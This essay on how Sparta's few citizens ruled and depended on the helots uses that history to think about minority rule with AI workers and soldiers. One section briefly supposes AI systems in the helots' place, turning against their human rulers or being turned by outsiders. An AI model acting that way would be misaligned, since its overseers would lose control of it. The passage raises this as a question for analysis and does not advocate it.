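# Sparta's rule over the helots and the prospect of minority rule with AI workers and soldiers

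## Sparta's citizens and helots, and what the comparison with AI asks

Sparta was a city-state in the southern Peloponnese and, by territory, the largest of the thousand or so city-states of ancient Greece. In the early fifth century BC it had perhaps eight or nine thousand full citizens, all men. A much larger unfree population, the helots, farmed the land for them, while the citizens gave their time to training, government and war. This arrangement lasted about three centuries, until a foreign invasion in 370/369 BC freed the helots of Messenia, the region to the west that Sparta had conquered.

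Small ruling groups have always needed other people to grow food, pay taxes and carry weapons. If AI systems could do most of that, the few people who controlled them might rule a country without much help from anyone else in it. Sparta is a useful comparison because its citizens were so few and relied so heavily on people they held by force.

### The four classes

Full citizens were called Spartiates. Hodkinson, in *Spartiates, helots and the direction of the agrarian economy*, describes them as landlords who lived in the cluster of villages that made up Sparta, sometimes two days' walk or more from their fields. The average household held about 20 hectares. Its helots probably owed a share of the crop, which the Spartiate used to feed his family and to give a monthly contribution of barley flour, wine, cheese and figs to his mess, the dining group where he had to eat each evening. A man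 who could not make this contribution lost his citizenship, so a Spartiate's political rank depended on helot farming.

The perioikoi, or "dwellers around", were free people who lived in several dozen dependent towns around Sparta. They ran their local affairs and fought in Sparta's army, but Hawkins (2011) notes in *Spartans and Perioikoi* that they could not hold office in Sparta or take part in its assembly. Cartledge and Spawforth write in *Boundaries* that the perioikoi lived on more marginal land than the helots, who lived in the fertile river valleys of Messenia and of Laconia, Sparta's home region.

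Less is known about the group just below the citizens. Their Greek name, *hypomeiones* or "inferiors", appears in only one passage of the Athenian historian Xenophon. Hawkins thinks it most likely means Spartans excluded from full citizenship, some because they could not pay their mess dues, others perhaps because they had shown cowardice or failed to complete the Spartan upbringing. They were free, and some served as soldiers.

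Helots made up the rest, and most of them farmed. Others worked as household servants or went on campaign with their masters. Historians still argue over whether to call them slaves or serfs, a choice that reflects a dispute about who controlled them. David Lewis, in a 2018 book on Greek slavery, holds that individual Spartiates owned their helots privately. Cartledge (2024), in *Sparta*, answers that the community held them, which is why only the state could free a helot. On either view, a master could not sell his helots abroad or free them to make followers of his own. Spartiates ruled the helots as a group, and no single citizen could easily turn his share of the workforce against the other citizens.

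### The conquest of Messenia

The earliest evidence comes from the surviving fragments of Tyrtaeus, a Spartan poet of the later seventh century BC, which van Wees discusses in *Conquerors and Serfs*. A Spartan king, Theopompus, took a place called Messene after a twenty-year war in the time of "the fathers of our fathers", probably early in the seventh century. Some inhabitants fled. Those who stayed had to hand over half of every harvest, and Tyrtaeus compared them to donkeys under heavy loads. They and their wives also had to wail at their masters' funerals. Sparta fought the Messenians again in Tyrtaeus's lifetime, and some ancient writers date the final subjection to the end of that war, around 600 BC.

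The historian Nino Luraghi doubts that a city could enslave a whole people where they lived, because nobody can reduce an independent community with its own leaders to slavery without enormous bloodshed. The sociologist Orlando Patterson, who compared slave systems across history, found that such attempts nearly always failed. Hodkinson replies that the people who fled in Tyrtaeus's verses were the wealthy landowners. The farmers left behind had lost the men who might have organised them, which would have made them much easier to enslave. He concedes, though, that the conquered "Messene" was probably only the country around Mount Ithome, in the east of the region, and nobody knows exactly when or how Sparta took the rest.

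Van Wees adds that Sparta was less unusual than it looks. He argues that between about 750 and 550 BC, Sicyon and Argos also conquered neighbours and kept them on the land as a subject workforce. His evidence for those cities is thin, but it weakens the objection that a city could not subjugate its neighbours in this way.

Conquest explains much of the helot population, but not all of it. Many Messenians escaped abroad whenever Sparta crushed a revolt, and van Wees supposes that their masters replaced them with bought slaves or other dependent workers. The Athenian historian Thucydides wrote that most of the rebels in a rising in the 460s were descendants of the old Messenians, so some may have had other origins. The origin of the helots in Laconia itself is even less clear.

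### Who wrote about the helots

No helot left an account. Alcock, in *Researching the Helots*, calls the sources "entirely non-indigenous" and compares the subject to a Rorschach test, in which each viewer sees something different in an inkblot. Tyrtaeus wrote in Sparta, but for the helots' masters. The main witnesses after him were foreigners: Herodotus, from the coast of Asia Minor, and then Thucydides and Xenophon.

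Cartledge points out that many of the other texts date from Hellenistic or Roman times, some from long after helotage had ended. Even Aristotle and the historian Ephorus wrote in the fourth century BC after Messenia became free, when Sparta may already have changed the terms on which it held its remaining helots.

Stories about the origins of Spartan rule show how unreliable late accounts can be. Soon after Messenia's liberation, Greeks began to claim that Sparta had conquered it several centuries before Theopompus, although Tyrtaeus had plainly written otherwise. *The Good Ole Days*, a short paper on Ephorus's history, summarises his version for Laconia. In his account, Sparta's founders drove out the natives and invited in immigrants, who received generous rights. The next generation took those rights away. Immigrants who accepted this became perioikoi, and those who resisted were defeated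 and became helots. Luraghi treats such stories as evidence for the politics of the time when people told them, and as almost useless for the centuries they describe.

The broad outline is still fairly reliable. Tyrtaeus, Herodotus and Thucydides had different loyalties and purposes, but all took for granted that a large unfree population worked for the Spartans. The details of how Sparta treated that population often come from much later or openly hostile writers, so each detail needs to be weighed separately.

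### How many helots there were

Most discussion starts from the battle of Plataea in 479 BC, where an alliance of Greek cities defeated a Persian army. Herodotus writes in *The Histories* that the ephors, five officials elected each year by the citizens, sent out 5,000 Spartans before dawn, with seven helots to attend each man. Another 5,000 hoplites, heavy infantry who fought in close formation, followed after daybreak, drawn from the perioikoi. In his list of the battle line, Herodotus gives the total number of light-armed helots as 35,000, all "equipped for war".

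In *Helot Numbers*, Scheidel checked the figure while relying as little as possible on ancient texts. He estimated how much barley the Spartiates' land could grow and how many people that barley could feed. Because nobody knows the inputs, he gave each a range and calculated the result for every combination. The most cautious calculation starts with 115,000 hectares, half of it fallow each year, and a poor yield of 650 kg per hectare.

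| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Land under crop in a given year | 57,500 hectares |
| Harvest | 37.4 million kg |
| Left after one sixth goes for seed | 31.1 million kg |
| Left after a tenth of that spoils | 28.0 million kg |
| Citizens' share | 6.7 to 11.3 million kg |
| Left for helots | 16.7 to 21.3 million kg |
| Helots fed, at 241 kg a head | about 69,000 to 88,000 |

The 241 kg is a year's barley for someone who eats 2,500 calories a day and gets 70% of them from grain. The citizens' share feeds about 30,000 people, the Spartiates and their families, and the upper estimate of that share is 50% more than they needed to eat. Assuming more land, better harvests and less food per helot raises the estimated number of helots, to about 219,000 at the top of Scheidel's range. The range works out to between a little over two and a little over seven helots for each member of a citizen family.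 Scheidel thinks even these figures are probably maxima, because some land may have gone unused and some of the grain went to perioikoi in exchange for goods and services.

Thomas Figueira, who used ancient testimony as well as the land, reached a similar estimate. A review, *Helots and Their Masters in Laconia and Messenia* (2005), reports his figures: plots of about 18 hectares, between 115,000 and 145,000 hectares in all, and at most seven helots to each Spartiate. He and Scheidel both estimated fewer helots than earlier scholars usually had. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Scheidel took his range for the land area and his high and low yields from Figueira.

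The cautious estimate allows only about 20,000 to 25,000 adult helot men, fit or unfit, fewer than the 35,000 Herodotus says Sparta sent to central Greece. Across his full range of assumptions, Scheidel gets between 17,700 and 55,800 men fit to march, and half of his combinations fall short of 35,000. He reaches that number only by assuming that harvests were excellent and that everyone, citizens included, ate very modestly. Even then, Sparta would have sent more than three in five of its able-bodied helots. Scheidel mentions the historian Peter Hunt's suggestion that Herodotus simply multiplied by a figure taken from the depth of the infantry formation. The 2005 review complains that Scheidel goes too far in setting ancient testimony aside. That may be fair in general, but the arithmetic makes this particular number unlikely, though not impossible.

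### Helots in the army of 479 BC

On Herodotus's figures, helots made up most of the Spartan army by head count. He allows one light-armed man for each hoplite outside the Spartiates' own contingent, which brings Sparta's whole force to 50,000, including 35,000 helots. Even if there had been only a third as many helots, they would still have outnumbered the hoplites.

Herodotus counts 10,000 hoplites, or heavy infantry, from Sparta and its territory, half of them Spartiates and half perioikoi. He expressly excludes the helots from this group. They came as attendants and light troops, and it is hard to tell how much they fought. Herodotus calls them a "guard" and stresses their equipment. Van Wees suspects that even this service was added to the helots' duties after the original settlement in Messenia.

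In 479 BC the Spartiates depended on two different populations. Helots fed them and followed them to war, while the perioikoi doubled their heavy infantry. Sparta had few citizens left in reserve. Scheidel estimates that it had between 6,000 and 6,800 citizens aged 20 to 50, and 5,000 were at Plataea.

From the 420s Sparta also armed helots as hoplites, and it freed many of them for that purpose. Meanwhile the citizen body shrank, and others had to fill the regular units. Most historians think these were perioikoi. Hawkins argues that they were inferiors, partly because Spartiates justified their privileges by the superiority of an all-Spartan battle line, and so had reason to keep perioikoi in separate units. No ancient author directly settles the question, but neither side thinks helots became the core of the regular line.

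### Dependence on labour and dependence on arms

Rulers can depend on their subjects in two ways, and the Spartan case shows why it helps to distinguish them. *Dependence on labour* is the need for subjects' work, or for the taxes they pay out of it. *Dependence on arms* is the need for their service as soldiers and police. Subjects whose labour the rulers need can work slowly, hide part of the crop or run away. Those the rulers need as soldiers or police can refuse an order or obey somebody else's.

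Sparta depended almost entirely on helot labour, so whenever Messenians fled, it lost farmers from land that supported citizens. But this dependence gave an individual helot very little protection, because a Spartiate could lose one farmer and still meet his mess dues. Helots gained real power over their masters only if a great many of them acted together, and whether they could do so shaped much of the later history.

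Argos suggests what a sudden shortage of men could do. Early in the fifth century the Spartans killed thousands of Argive soldiers near Sepeia, and Argos then gave citizen rights to a subject farming population of its own. Herodotus told this with some horror, as a story of slaves who ran the city until the dead men's sons grew up and threw them out. Aristotle wrote more drily that the Argives "were forced to admit" some of their dependants. Van Wees takes these as two versions of the same event. When the Argives tried to reverse the grant, civil war broke out. They won, but the defeated who had not fled abroad still became citizens.

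A shortage of soldiers may well have won these farmers what generations of field work had not, though the ancient accounts describe a lack of men in general, and Argos may have needed husbands and heads of households as much as soldiers. Sparta faced no such pressure in those years because it had more subjects and still had enough perioikoi.

A government can also depend on its people for work or for military service without depending on them for both. One with a large income from oil can do without most of its people's work and still need them as soldiers. One with automated weapons might be able to fight without its subjects but still need their taxes. AI differs from both oil and automated weapons because it might reduce the two needs together.

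### Two ways to read the comparison

"Sparta with AI" can mean two different things, and an argument that switches between them will go wrong. The historians above all write about Greece, so what follows is inference from their work.

On one reading of the comparison, ordinary people are in the helots' position. A small group commands AI systems that farm, build, keep order and fight, and it rules over a majority without political rights, as the Spartiates did. The main difference is that the Spartiates depended on their helots. A Spartiate who drove his helots off the land would soon have had no food to contribute to his mess, and would have lost his vote as a result. Rulers whose machines did the farming would not have this reason to keep anyone.

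Rulers with AI workers and soldiers might not need their subjects, but they would not necessarily treat them worse than Sparta treated the helots. They would have less reason to force them to hand over crops, and perhaps less reason to fear them. Sparta's history can't settle the question, because its rulers always needed the helots. It can show how much, or how little, being needed helped the helots.

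The other reading puts the AI systems in the helots' place. They are the dependent class that does the work and, before long, carries the arms, and the human rulers rely on them as completely as the Spartiates relied on the harvest from Messenia. The worry is then whether the systems would keep obeying under strain, or after an outsider had tried to turn them against their rulers, and whether it would be wise to give them weapons as well as work.

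The structure here matches Sparta closely, but the motives may not. Helots had families and homes, and the Messenians among them had some memory of a country of their own. They wanted freedom for reasons any Greek could understand. Whether an AI system's aims conflict with those of the people who run it depends on how its developers built and trained it, and Greek history can't settle that. We can still learn from Sparta what happens when workers stop obeying a ruling group that has let its own ability to do the work lapse.

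This second reading leaves open what status everyone else would have. Some might resemble the perioikoi, free and useful but without a vote. Others might have no role the rulers needed filled, which would put them back in the position the first reading describes. Both readings could be true of the same country at once, because rulers who came to depend more on machines would need their subjects less.

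## How Sparta controlled the helots in ordinary years

Ancient writers describe only a few helot revolts in about three centuries. In most years the helots ploughed, harvested and handed over their masters' share of the crop, while the Spartiates trained and dined together. Sparta kept control partly through violence and the threat of it, but many helots also had a household of their own, a share of the crop and a master who lived a day or two's walk away. The sources say much more about the violence, which Greeks elsewhere found strange enough to write about.

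### The declaration of war and the krypteia

Every year, the new ephors formally declared war on the helots as soon as they took office. Aristotle recorded this in a work now lost. We know of it because Plutarch repeated it more than four centuries later in his *Life of Lycurgus*, about Sparta's legendary lawgiver.

Aristotle gave a religious reason for the ephors' declaration of war on the helots. Greeks believed that killing someone polluted the killer, who then needed purification, unless the victim was an enemy in war. The declaration made the helots enemies, so any Spartan could kill one without pollution. This mattered a good deal in Sparta, whose people, Herodotus reports, were known for putting the gods' business before men's. Cartledge thinks Sparta may be the only state in history to have declared war on its own main workforce. He adds that a Spartan who killed a helot faced no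 legal penalty either.

Singor (1993), in *Spartan Land Lots and Helot Rents*, suspects that Aristotle's explanation came after the fact. He imagines the early Spartans invading Messenia every year as the crops ripened, then meeting in late summer to disband the army and acclaim new ephors. The ephors' first act was to keep the war going in name. On this view, the declaration was a relic of real campaigns. This is guesswork, but it fits how the Spartans otherwise treated the helots, as a defeated enemy who still owed the winners their spoils.

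The krypteia, whose name comes from a Greek word for "hidden", put the declaration into practice, at least in Plutarch's version. From time to time the magistrates sent the most discreet of the young warriors into the country with daggers and a few supplies. They hid during the day, and at night they came down to the roads and killed every helot they caught. They often also went through the fields and killed the strongest men working there. An ancient summary of Aristotle's lost work has a shorter, matching account, in which armed men still went out in the author's own day and killed as many helots as they thought necessary.

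In Plato's *Laws*, written around the middle of the fourth century BC, a Spartan character praises the krypteia as training in endurance but does not mention the killing of helots. He says the young men went barefoot in winter, slept without bedding, had no servants and roamed the whole country by day and by night.

Plato's and Aristotle's accounts of the krypteia don't really contradict each other. Plato's Spartan is listing customs that teach men to bear hardship, so he has no reason to mention the killing of helots. Plato and Aristotle also knew each other well and wrote within a few decades of each other, so they probably meant the same institution. Xenophon's failure to mention the krypteia is harder to explain, because he knew Sparta at first hand and wrote a short book about its way of life. Nobody recorded how many young men took part in a given year or how many helots they killed.

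Historians also disagree about what it was for. Henri Jeanmaire compared it to the initiation rites of secret societies in Africa, because lone, half-wild young men with daggers were the opposite of the disciplined hoplites they would become. Richard Talbert thought it was meant to get young Spartiates used to killing. Singor suggests that it served as a curfew. If the helots lived in villages, patrols that killed anyone on the roads after dark would have kept them from meeting people from other villages.

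The krypteia could have served all these purposes at once. Enforcing a curfew takes few killings once everyone knows about it, so the krypteia might have frightened a great many helots while killing only a handful in most years. Killing the strongest men in the fields, by contrast, removed the most likely leaders and must have deprived some landlord of a good worker.

Plutarch refused to believe that Lycurgus had set up anything so cruel, because he considered Lycurgus's other laws mild and just. He supposed that the worst treatment began after the earthquake and revolt of the 460s. His reasoning is poor because it depends on the character of a man who may never have existed, but the date could be right. No clear evidence for either the krypteia or the declaration of war dates from before the fourth century BC, so we cannot safely assume that the Spartans of 600 BC had them.

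### Humiliation

Plutarch also describes cruelty for show. The Spartans made helots drink large amounts of strong wine and brought them into the messes to show the young men what drunkenness looked like. They also ordered helots to sing vulgar songs and dance ridiculous dances, and forbade them the nobler kind. According to one story, when the Thebans invaded Laconia in 369 BC, they told captured helots to sing the works of Terpander, Alcman and Spendon, poets whom the Spartans admired. The helots declined because their masters did not allow it.

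Plutarch took this as proof of how thoroughly Sparta had subjugated the helots. But the captives may have been acting sensibly, since their masters would still be there after the Thebans went home.

Myron of Priene, who wrote a history of the Messenian wars in the third century BC, said that every helot had to wear a dogskin cap and a leather jerkin. By his account, helots received a fixed number of blows each year, whether or not they had done anything wrong, so that they would never forget they were slaves. The authorities could put a helot to death if he looked stronger than a slave should, and they punished masters who let their helots grow fat.

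Myron is the only source for the annual beating, and his sympathies lay with the Messenians. The travel writer Pausanias, who used his history, complained that Myron cared little whether he was telling the truth. Poor Greek countrymen also commonly wore leather caps and skins, so Myron may have mistaken working clothes for a badge of shame.

The duty to mourn at masters' funerals has much better support, because Tyrtaeus mentioned it to Spartans, in Sparta, with evident satisfaction. Van Wees explains that it hurt because helots had to lament a man who was neither family nor friend, as captive women do in the *Iliad* when they wail over a dead man but weep "each for her own sorrows".

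These customs probably shaped the Spartiates' attitudes as much as the helots'. Most slaves in Athens were foreigners, recognizable by their names or accents. Helots were Greeks who worshipped the same gods as their masters, so a boy growing up in Sparta had to learn to see them as a different and lower sort of person. Showing him a drunk helot at dinner was one way to teach him this.

### Keeping weapons out of reach

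The evidence that Spartans took precautions with their weapons comes from two Athenians who admired Sparta and had no wish to make it look frightened. Critias, a politician and writer who died in 403 BC, wrote that a Spartan at home removed the armband from his shield because he distrusted the helots. A hoplite held his shield by putting his forearm through this band, so a stolen shield was nearly useless without it. On campaign, the Spartan left the band on because he might need the shield quickly, but he walked about with his spear in hand so that he would have the advantage over any helot who seized a shield. Critias adds that distrust of the helots also led the Spartans to invent special locks for their doors.

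Xenophon noticed similar habits in the army's camps. During the day, sentries stood by the stacked arms and faced inwards to watch friends rather than the enemy. He wrote that the men always carried their spears for the same reason that they kept the slaves away from the weapons.

Xenophon's remark about weapons on campaign is weak evidence on its own, since any army with thousands of unfree servants might have locked up its spears. Critias provides stronger evidence because he describes the precautions Spartans took in their own homes in peacetime. Both writers knew Sparta in the late fifth century BC or after, and earlier Spartans may have been less cautious. If Herodotus is right, the helots who marched to Plataea in 479 BC carried their own weapons.

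### What the helots handed over

Singor counts only four ancient passages that bear directly on the helots' rent. The oldest, from around 640 BC, is the half share in Tyrtaeus. Myron says the Spartans fixed a "share" that the helots had to hand over for ever. In a collection of Spartan customs, Plutarch reports a curse on any landlord who took more than his due. He says its purpose was that the helots would work willingly for a small profit and the Spartans would not grow greedy. In the *Life of Lycurgus* he puts the rent at 70 medimnoi of barley for each citizen and 12 for his wife, plus wine and oil. A medimnos was about 73 litres in Laconia, so the barley came to roughly 6,000 litres a year.

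On a hypothetical helot farm that normally yields 28 medimnoi, a half share and a fixed rent of 14 would take the same amount in a normal year but different amounts when the harvest was larger or smaller.

| Harvest | Helots keep under a half share | Helots keep under a fixed rent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (poor year) | 10 | 6 |
| 28 (normal year) | 14 | 14 |
| 36 (good year) | 18 | 22 |

Under a fixed rent, the helots keep the whole gain from any improvement and bear the whole loss when the crop fails. Under a half share, the landlord shares gains and losses equally with them, so he has a reason to interfere, because he profits if his helots work harder and loses if they hide grain. With a fixed rent, he only has to check that the right number of sacks arrives.

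Hodkinson thinks the half share, or something like it, lasted throughout the archaic and classical periods, and the fixed amounts reflect reforms of the third century BC. Singor puts the change much earlier, perhaps in the first half of the fifth century. He thinks the Spartans were worried about growing differences of wealth, so they limited what any citizen could collect in total from his helots. The 82 medimnoi would then be a maximum, more than twice what a man needed to keep his citizenship.

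Singor's date assumes that an egalitarian society was trying to save itself, and there is little direct evidence of that. He also links the 70 medimnoi to the seven helots that Herodotus gives to each Spartiate, but I think the match between two such convenient numbers is probably a coincidence. Hodkinson's version requires less speculation. It leaves the curse without a clear date, but the curse could still make sense under sharecropping, because a landlord can cheat a sharecropper by taking more than half.

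By Singor's estimates, giving up half the harvest could leave a helot family short of food. He puts the yield of the smallest workable helot farm at 25 to 30 medimnoi a year and assumes that a quarter of the harvest was kept for seed. From a harvest of 28 medimnoi, the helots would keep 14, one less than a family of four needed to eat. If the landlord supplied the 7 medimnoi of seed and the missing one from his own half, he would have 6 left. A Spartiate needed perhaps 30 to 35 medimnoi for his mess dues and household, and Singor reckons that he needed at least six or seven such farms.

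The poorest helots depended on their masters for seed and sometimes for food. A master who could withhold next year's seed had little need for violence. Helots on larger holdings did better. Herodotus says some sold loot after Plataea, others owned boats, and in the late third century BC about 6,000 Laconian helots each paid 500 drachmas for their freedom. Singor thinks a fixed rent explains such savings more easily, while Hodkinson attributes them to sharecropping, which would have favoured families with many workers and few small children. The savings show only that some families had a surplus to sell.

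### Absent masters and helot villages

Hodkinson tried to work out what helot life was like by comparing it with better-documented systems, mainly Russian serfdom and slavery in the American South and in Africa. He found that the workers' legal status mattered less than whether the owner wanted labour or a share of the produce, whether he lived on the estate, and whether the workers lived together in villages.

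Most American slaveholders lived on their plantations and directed the work themselves, which left the slaves little independence. On the coast of South Carolina, though, many rich owners lived in Charleston and left daily management to a "driver" who was himself a slave. The slaves there usually had a set task each day and could work for themselves once they finished it, and some built up a little property.

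In Russia, minor squires who lived on their estates kept close control of their serfs. Great nobles, away in Moscow or with the army, often preferred to collect dues and leave the farming to the village commune, an assembly dominated by heads of households. The commune divided up the land, decided what to plant and collected what the village owed. Even when a lord appointed a steward, he usually chose a serf.

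Spartiates resembled these absentees, at least in Messenia. A citizen who was due at his mess every evening can't have supervised land 40 to 70 km away over the mountains, often in several pieces. Hodkinson infers that he relied on certain helots to manage it, and suggests that these may have been the *mnôionomoi*, whom an ancient dictionary of rare words defines as "leaders of the helots". A single dictionary entry is weak evidence, but somebody had to organise the sowing and make sure the grain reached Sparta.

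Archaeology supports a sharp difference between the regions. A survey of about 70 square km of hills east and north-east of Sparta found at least 87 small settlements from the sixth century BC, but 46 from soon after 450 BC. Part of this area may have belonged to perioikoi, but the strip nearest Sparta was almost certainly Spartiate land, and the number of settlements there fell from 16 to 10. Most of the farms in that strip had no large storage jars, which suggests that the crop went straight to the masters in Sparta. In western Messenia, a survey of 40 square km found just six settlements from the archaic period and four from the classical. One of them, at Romanou, covered around 20 hectares and probably housed well over a thousand people.

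Helots near Sparta lived on scattered farms where their masters could watch them, and some masters moved them when the land failed. Those in Messenia often lived in large villages, where they managed much of their own business. They could marry within the village, settle quarrels and bring up children who would probably stay nearby. The contrast with American slavery is greatest in these villages. Hodkinson cites estimates that in the upper South, forced separation broke up about a third of first marriages and parted nearly half of all children from at least one parent.

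Singor's view of helot family life is bleaker. He argues that helots belonged to a master more than to a piece of land, so a Spartiate's heirs had to divide his helots along with his land. One son might inherit fields with nobody to work them, while another inherited a helot family with too little land to feed it. Masters who were falling into poverty would then have demanded more from their helots or got rid of them. Hodkinson replies, in effect, that a new owner had good reason to keep farmers who knew the soil. Both must have happened, but nobody can say how often.

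Village life also gave some helots a position to protect. Russian village leaders often used the power that landowners gave them to exploit their neighbours, and Hodkinson suspects that leading helots did much the same. A helot whose standing in the village came partly from dealing with the masters had a reason to prevent unrest. This would help explain how a few thousand men in Sparta controlled people two days' walk away without, as far as we know, large garrisons there. However, no source shows a *mnôionomos* informing on anyone, and the idea comes almost entirely from comparison with other societies.

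### Who could sell, free or kill a helot

The dispute between David Lewis and Cartledge over whether helots were private slaves depends partly on a sentence by Ephorus, who wrote that the holder of a helot could neither free him nor sell him "outside the boundaries". If Sparta banned only sales abroad, then one Spartiate could presumably sell a helot to another, which looks like private ownership. Cartledge considers Ephorus's statement dubious. Jean Ducat, who wrote a standard book on the helots, accepted that Spartiates sold helots to each other but thought they usually sold the land with them, so the helots stayed where they were.

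Cartledge puts more weight on what the Spartans did as a community. They declared war on the helots as one body, and in a treaty with Athens in 421 BC they referred to the helots by a collective noun, *hē douleia*, roughly "the slave class". He also warns against looking for a neat legal answer, because Sparta had no written laws or professional jurists and Greek ideas of ownership were hazy everywhere. In a review of Lewis's book, Thomas Figueira objected that Lewis treated sources from very different periods as if they described one unchanging system.

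The evidence suggests that individual masters and the community divided power over the helots. In daily life a helot worked for a particular master, who took the rent and could lend him to a friend for a hunting trip, as he might lend a dog or a horse. The community decided whether to free helots and, through the krypteia, whether to kill them.

This division mattered for control because what suited one landlord might endanger the rest. An easygoing master might enjoy a quiet life while his helots grew strong and confident enough to threaten his neighbours. A greedy one might provoke a revolt that others would have to put down. The penalty Myron reports for masters whose helots grew fat would deal with the first problem, and the curse on excessive rents with the second. Neither rule has a reliable date, and the two may never have been in force together, but under each the community would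 overrule individual masters to protect them all.

Only the Spartan state could free a helot, so a Spartiate could not promise him freedom in return for years of good service. Athenian owners could make that promise to their slaves, and a freed man often stayed tied to his former owner. Cartledge notes that Sparta freed helots mainly when it was short of soldiers, so a helot's hope of freedom depended largely on the state's needs in war.

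The krypteia makes the most sense if the community's claim to the helots came before that of individual citizens. If helots were only private property, the young men the state sent to kill them were destroying other citizens' wealth. Perhaps the landlords accepted these losses in return for security. Lewis could fairly answer that many states have killed or confiscated privately owned slaves in response to perceived threats, and that the slaves were still property.

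### How dangerous were the helots?

The modern argument goes back to the Marxist Oxford historian G.E.M. de Ste. Croix and his 1972 book on the origins of the Peloponnesian War, the long war between Athens and Sparta that began in 431 BC. As Low (2024) explains in *The Origins of the Peloponnesian War, the Origins of the Peloponnesian War*, he argued that the helots put Sparta in a "uniquely dangerous position" because they would rise if they got the chance, and an attack from outside might give them one. In his account, Sparta therefore had to keep every possible attacker at a distance, which is why the growth of Athenian power frightened it so badly. Ste. Croix blamed Sparta for the war because it had brought this "curse" on itself by enslaving the helots.

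Ste. Croix called the relationship between Spartans and helots a class struggle, a term he did not yet apply to masters and slaves elsewhere in Greece. His pupil Cartledge has defended much the same view for decades. He can point to the treaty of 421 BC, in which Sparta had the Athenians promise to help if the slaves revolted. Governments do not usually reveal such a weakness to a recent enemy, and the two cities displayed the text in major sanctuaries.

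Both sides also cite a sentence of Thucydides in support. He was explaining why the Spartans of the 420s were glad to send some helots away to fight, and the Greek is ambiguous. It can mean either that most Spartan institutions existed to guard against the helots, or only that most of Sparta's dealings with the helots were meant to guard against them. Only the first reading makes the helots central to Spartan society, since the second means little more than that slaveholders watched their slaves.

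The review *Helots and Their Masters in Laconia and Messenia* names Arlette Roobaert, Richard Talbert and Michael Whitby as scholars who doubt that the Spartans greatly feared the helots. They stress that the helots were mostly quiet. Plataea supports their view, since rulers who greatly feared a revolt would hardly have sent most of their fighting men so far from home. But a Persian army was in central Greece at the time, and the helots who went on the campaign could not revolt at home.

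Whitby (2002), in a review of Cartledge's essays titled *Paul Cartledge, Spartan Reflections*, objects to his argument partly because of its chronology. Cartledge explains Sparta's peculiar system of equality among citizens by the threat from the helots. Yet he accepts that the Spartans tried to conquer neighbouring Tegea in the mid-sixth century to get more helots, which people terrified of their workforce wouldn't usually do. Whitby adds that the citizen body was still large in 480 BC, when Sparta already had its military reputation.

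Whitby also disagrees with Cartledge about the secret killing of some 2,000 helots in the 420s. Cartledge thinks Thucydides told this story because it was typical of how Sparta treated the helots. Whitby reads it as an exceptional response to an emergency, the Athenian occupation of Pylos on the Messenian coast, and thinks Thucydides generalised from that one case. Cartledge also trusts the account because Thucydides admits elsewhere that he could not find out the size of the Spartan army, and so, he reasons, would have admitted any doubts here. Whitby replies that nobody would accept the same argument in defence of Herodotus. He doesn't expect the two sides ever to agree.

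In *Fafner and the Rhinemaidens’ Treasure, Fifty Years On* (2024), Lewis tests the claim, which Ste. Croix had defended half a century earlier, that Sparta could not send large numbers of citizen hoplites abroad without exposing itself to the helots. He concludes that later research has undone some of Ste. Croix's arguments, that others still stand, and that evidence Ste. Croix overlooked strengthens the case. Lewis rejects Cartledge's view of who owned the helots but ends up close to him on the danger they posed. These positions are compatible because privately owned slaves can threaten a state just as easily as communally owned ones.

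Neither long periods of quiet nor elaborate precautions are enough on their own to show how dangerous the helots were. The helots may have been quiet because the precautions worked, and the Spartans may have kept up old precautions after the threat had faded. Pellerin (2024), in *The Spartan Crucible*, accepts the traditional picture of a society that lived in fear, but observes that the fear also held the citizens together and justified the harsh discipline they imposed on each other. If so, the Spartans had a motive to exaggerate the danger, and their anxiety is a poor measure of how many helots were ready to fight.

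I think the sceptics are right about most years and Ste. Croix is right about what the Spartans had to plan for. Even an unlikely revolt could shape policy, because one successful revolt could end the citizens' way of life. The treaty of 421 BC is the best evidence that the Spartans thought this way. Whitby's point about Tegea is a good reason not to assume they already had this fear in the sixth century, when the citizens were more numerous and, as far as anyone knows, were still looking for more helots.

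The danger of revolt also varied by region. Cartledge thinks the Messenians' large settlements help explain why they revolted when slaves elsewhere in Greece so rarely did. Helots near Sparta had to cross open country to the next farm to plan anything, while a thousand people at Romanou could do so at home and already had leaders they were used to following. Messenian communities also made offerings at Bronze Age tombs to heroes from before the conquest, a practice almost unknown among the helots of Laconia.

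## The revolt after the earthquake of about 464 BC

About fifteen years after the battle of Plataea, an earthquake wrecked Sparta and helots rose against the survivors. The best account is in Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation). He gave the revolt only a few short chapters because he was explaining how Athens and Sparta became enemies. Most of the vivid detail comes from Diodorus, a Sicilian Greek of the first century BC, and Plutarch, who wrote more than five hundred years after the event.

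### The earthquake

Before the earthquake, the island of Thasos had revolted from Athens and asked Sparta to help by invading Attica, the territory around Athens. According to Thucydides, the Spartans secretly agreed, but the earthquake and the helot revolt kept them at home. Thasos surrendered in the third year of the Athenian siege.

The life of the Athenian general Cimon in *Plutarch's Lives* (1914 translation) describes peaks breaking off Mount Taygetus and only five houses left standing in Sparta. A gymnasium collapsed on a group of young men, but some boys who had been exercising with them escaped because they had just run outside after a hare. The hare may be a legend, but Plutarch adds that in his own day the young men's tomb was still called Seismatias, from the Greek word for earthquake.

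Diodorus put the dead at more than 20,000 Lacedaemonians, a term that can include perioikoi as well as Spartiates. Scheidel's calculations allow for only about 30,000 people in all the Spartiate families. If most of the dead came from those families, they lost more than a third of their members at once. Losses that high are hard to believe, because Sparta was a loose cluster of villages where most houses had a single storey of wood or mud brick, and the survivors could still form an army. The earthquake was probably severe, with a magnitude of about 7.2 if it came from the fault whose scarp geologists have traced near Sparta. Anywhere from hundreds to several thousand citizens could have died.

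The Spartans believed they had brought the disaster on themselves by angering Poseidon, the god of earthquakes. Some time earlier, they had removed helots who had taken refuge in his sanctuary at Taenarum, in the far south of Laconia, and killed them. Pausanias, in his *Description of Greece*, also blames the earthquake on Poseidon's anger at the Spartans' treatment of suppliants. Cartledge thinks the helots had a special attachment to this sanctuary, so the belief that Poseidon had punished their masters may well have encouraged them to revolt.

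### From Sparta to Mount Ithome

Plutarch credits King Archidamus with saving the city. While people were pulling their valuables out of the ruins, he ordered the trumpeter to sound the signal for an enemy attack, and they ran to him with their weapons. Helots from the surrounding country had gathered to kill the survivors. When they found the Spartans drawn up for battle, they withdrew and began an open war, and the Messenians joined them.

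Plutarch's taste for great men may have partly shaped the scene. If it is broadly true, some of the first rebels came from Laconia, where helots lived on scattered farms and would presumably have found it hardest to organise. Pausanias mentions only helots of Messenian origin, while Thucydides' account allows that others took part.

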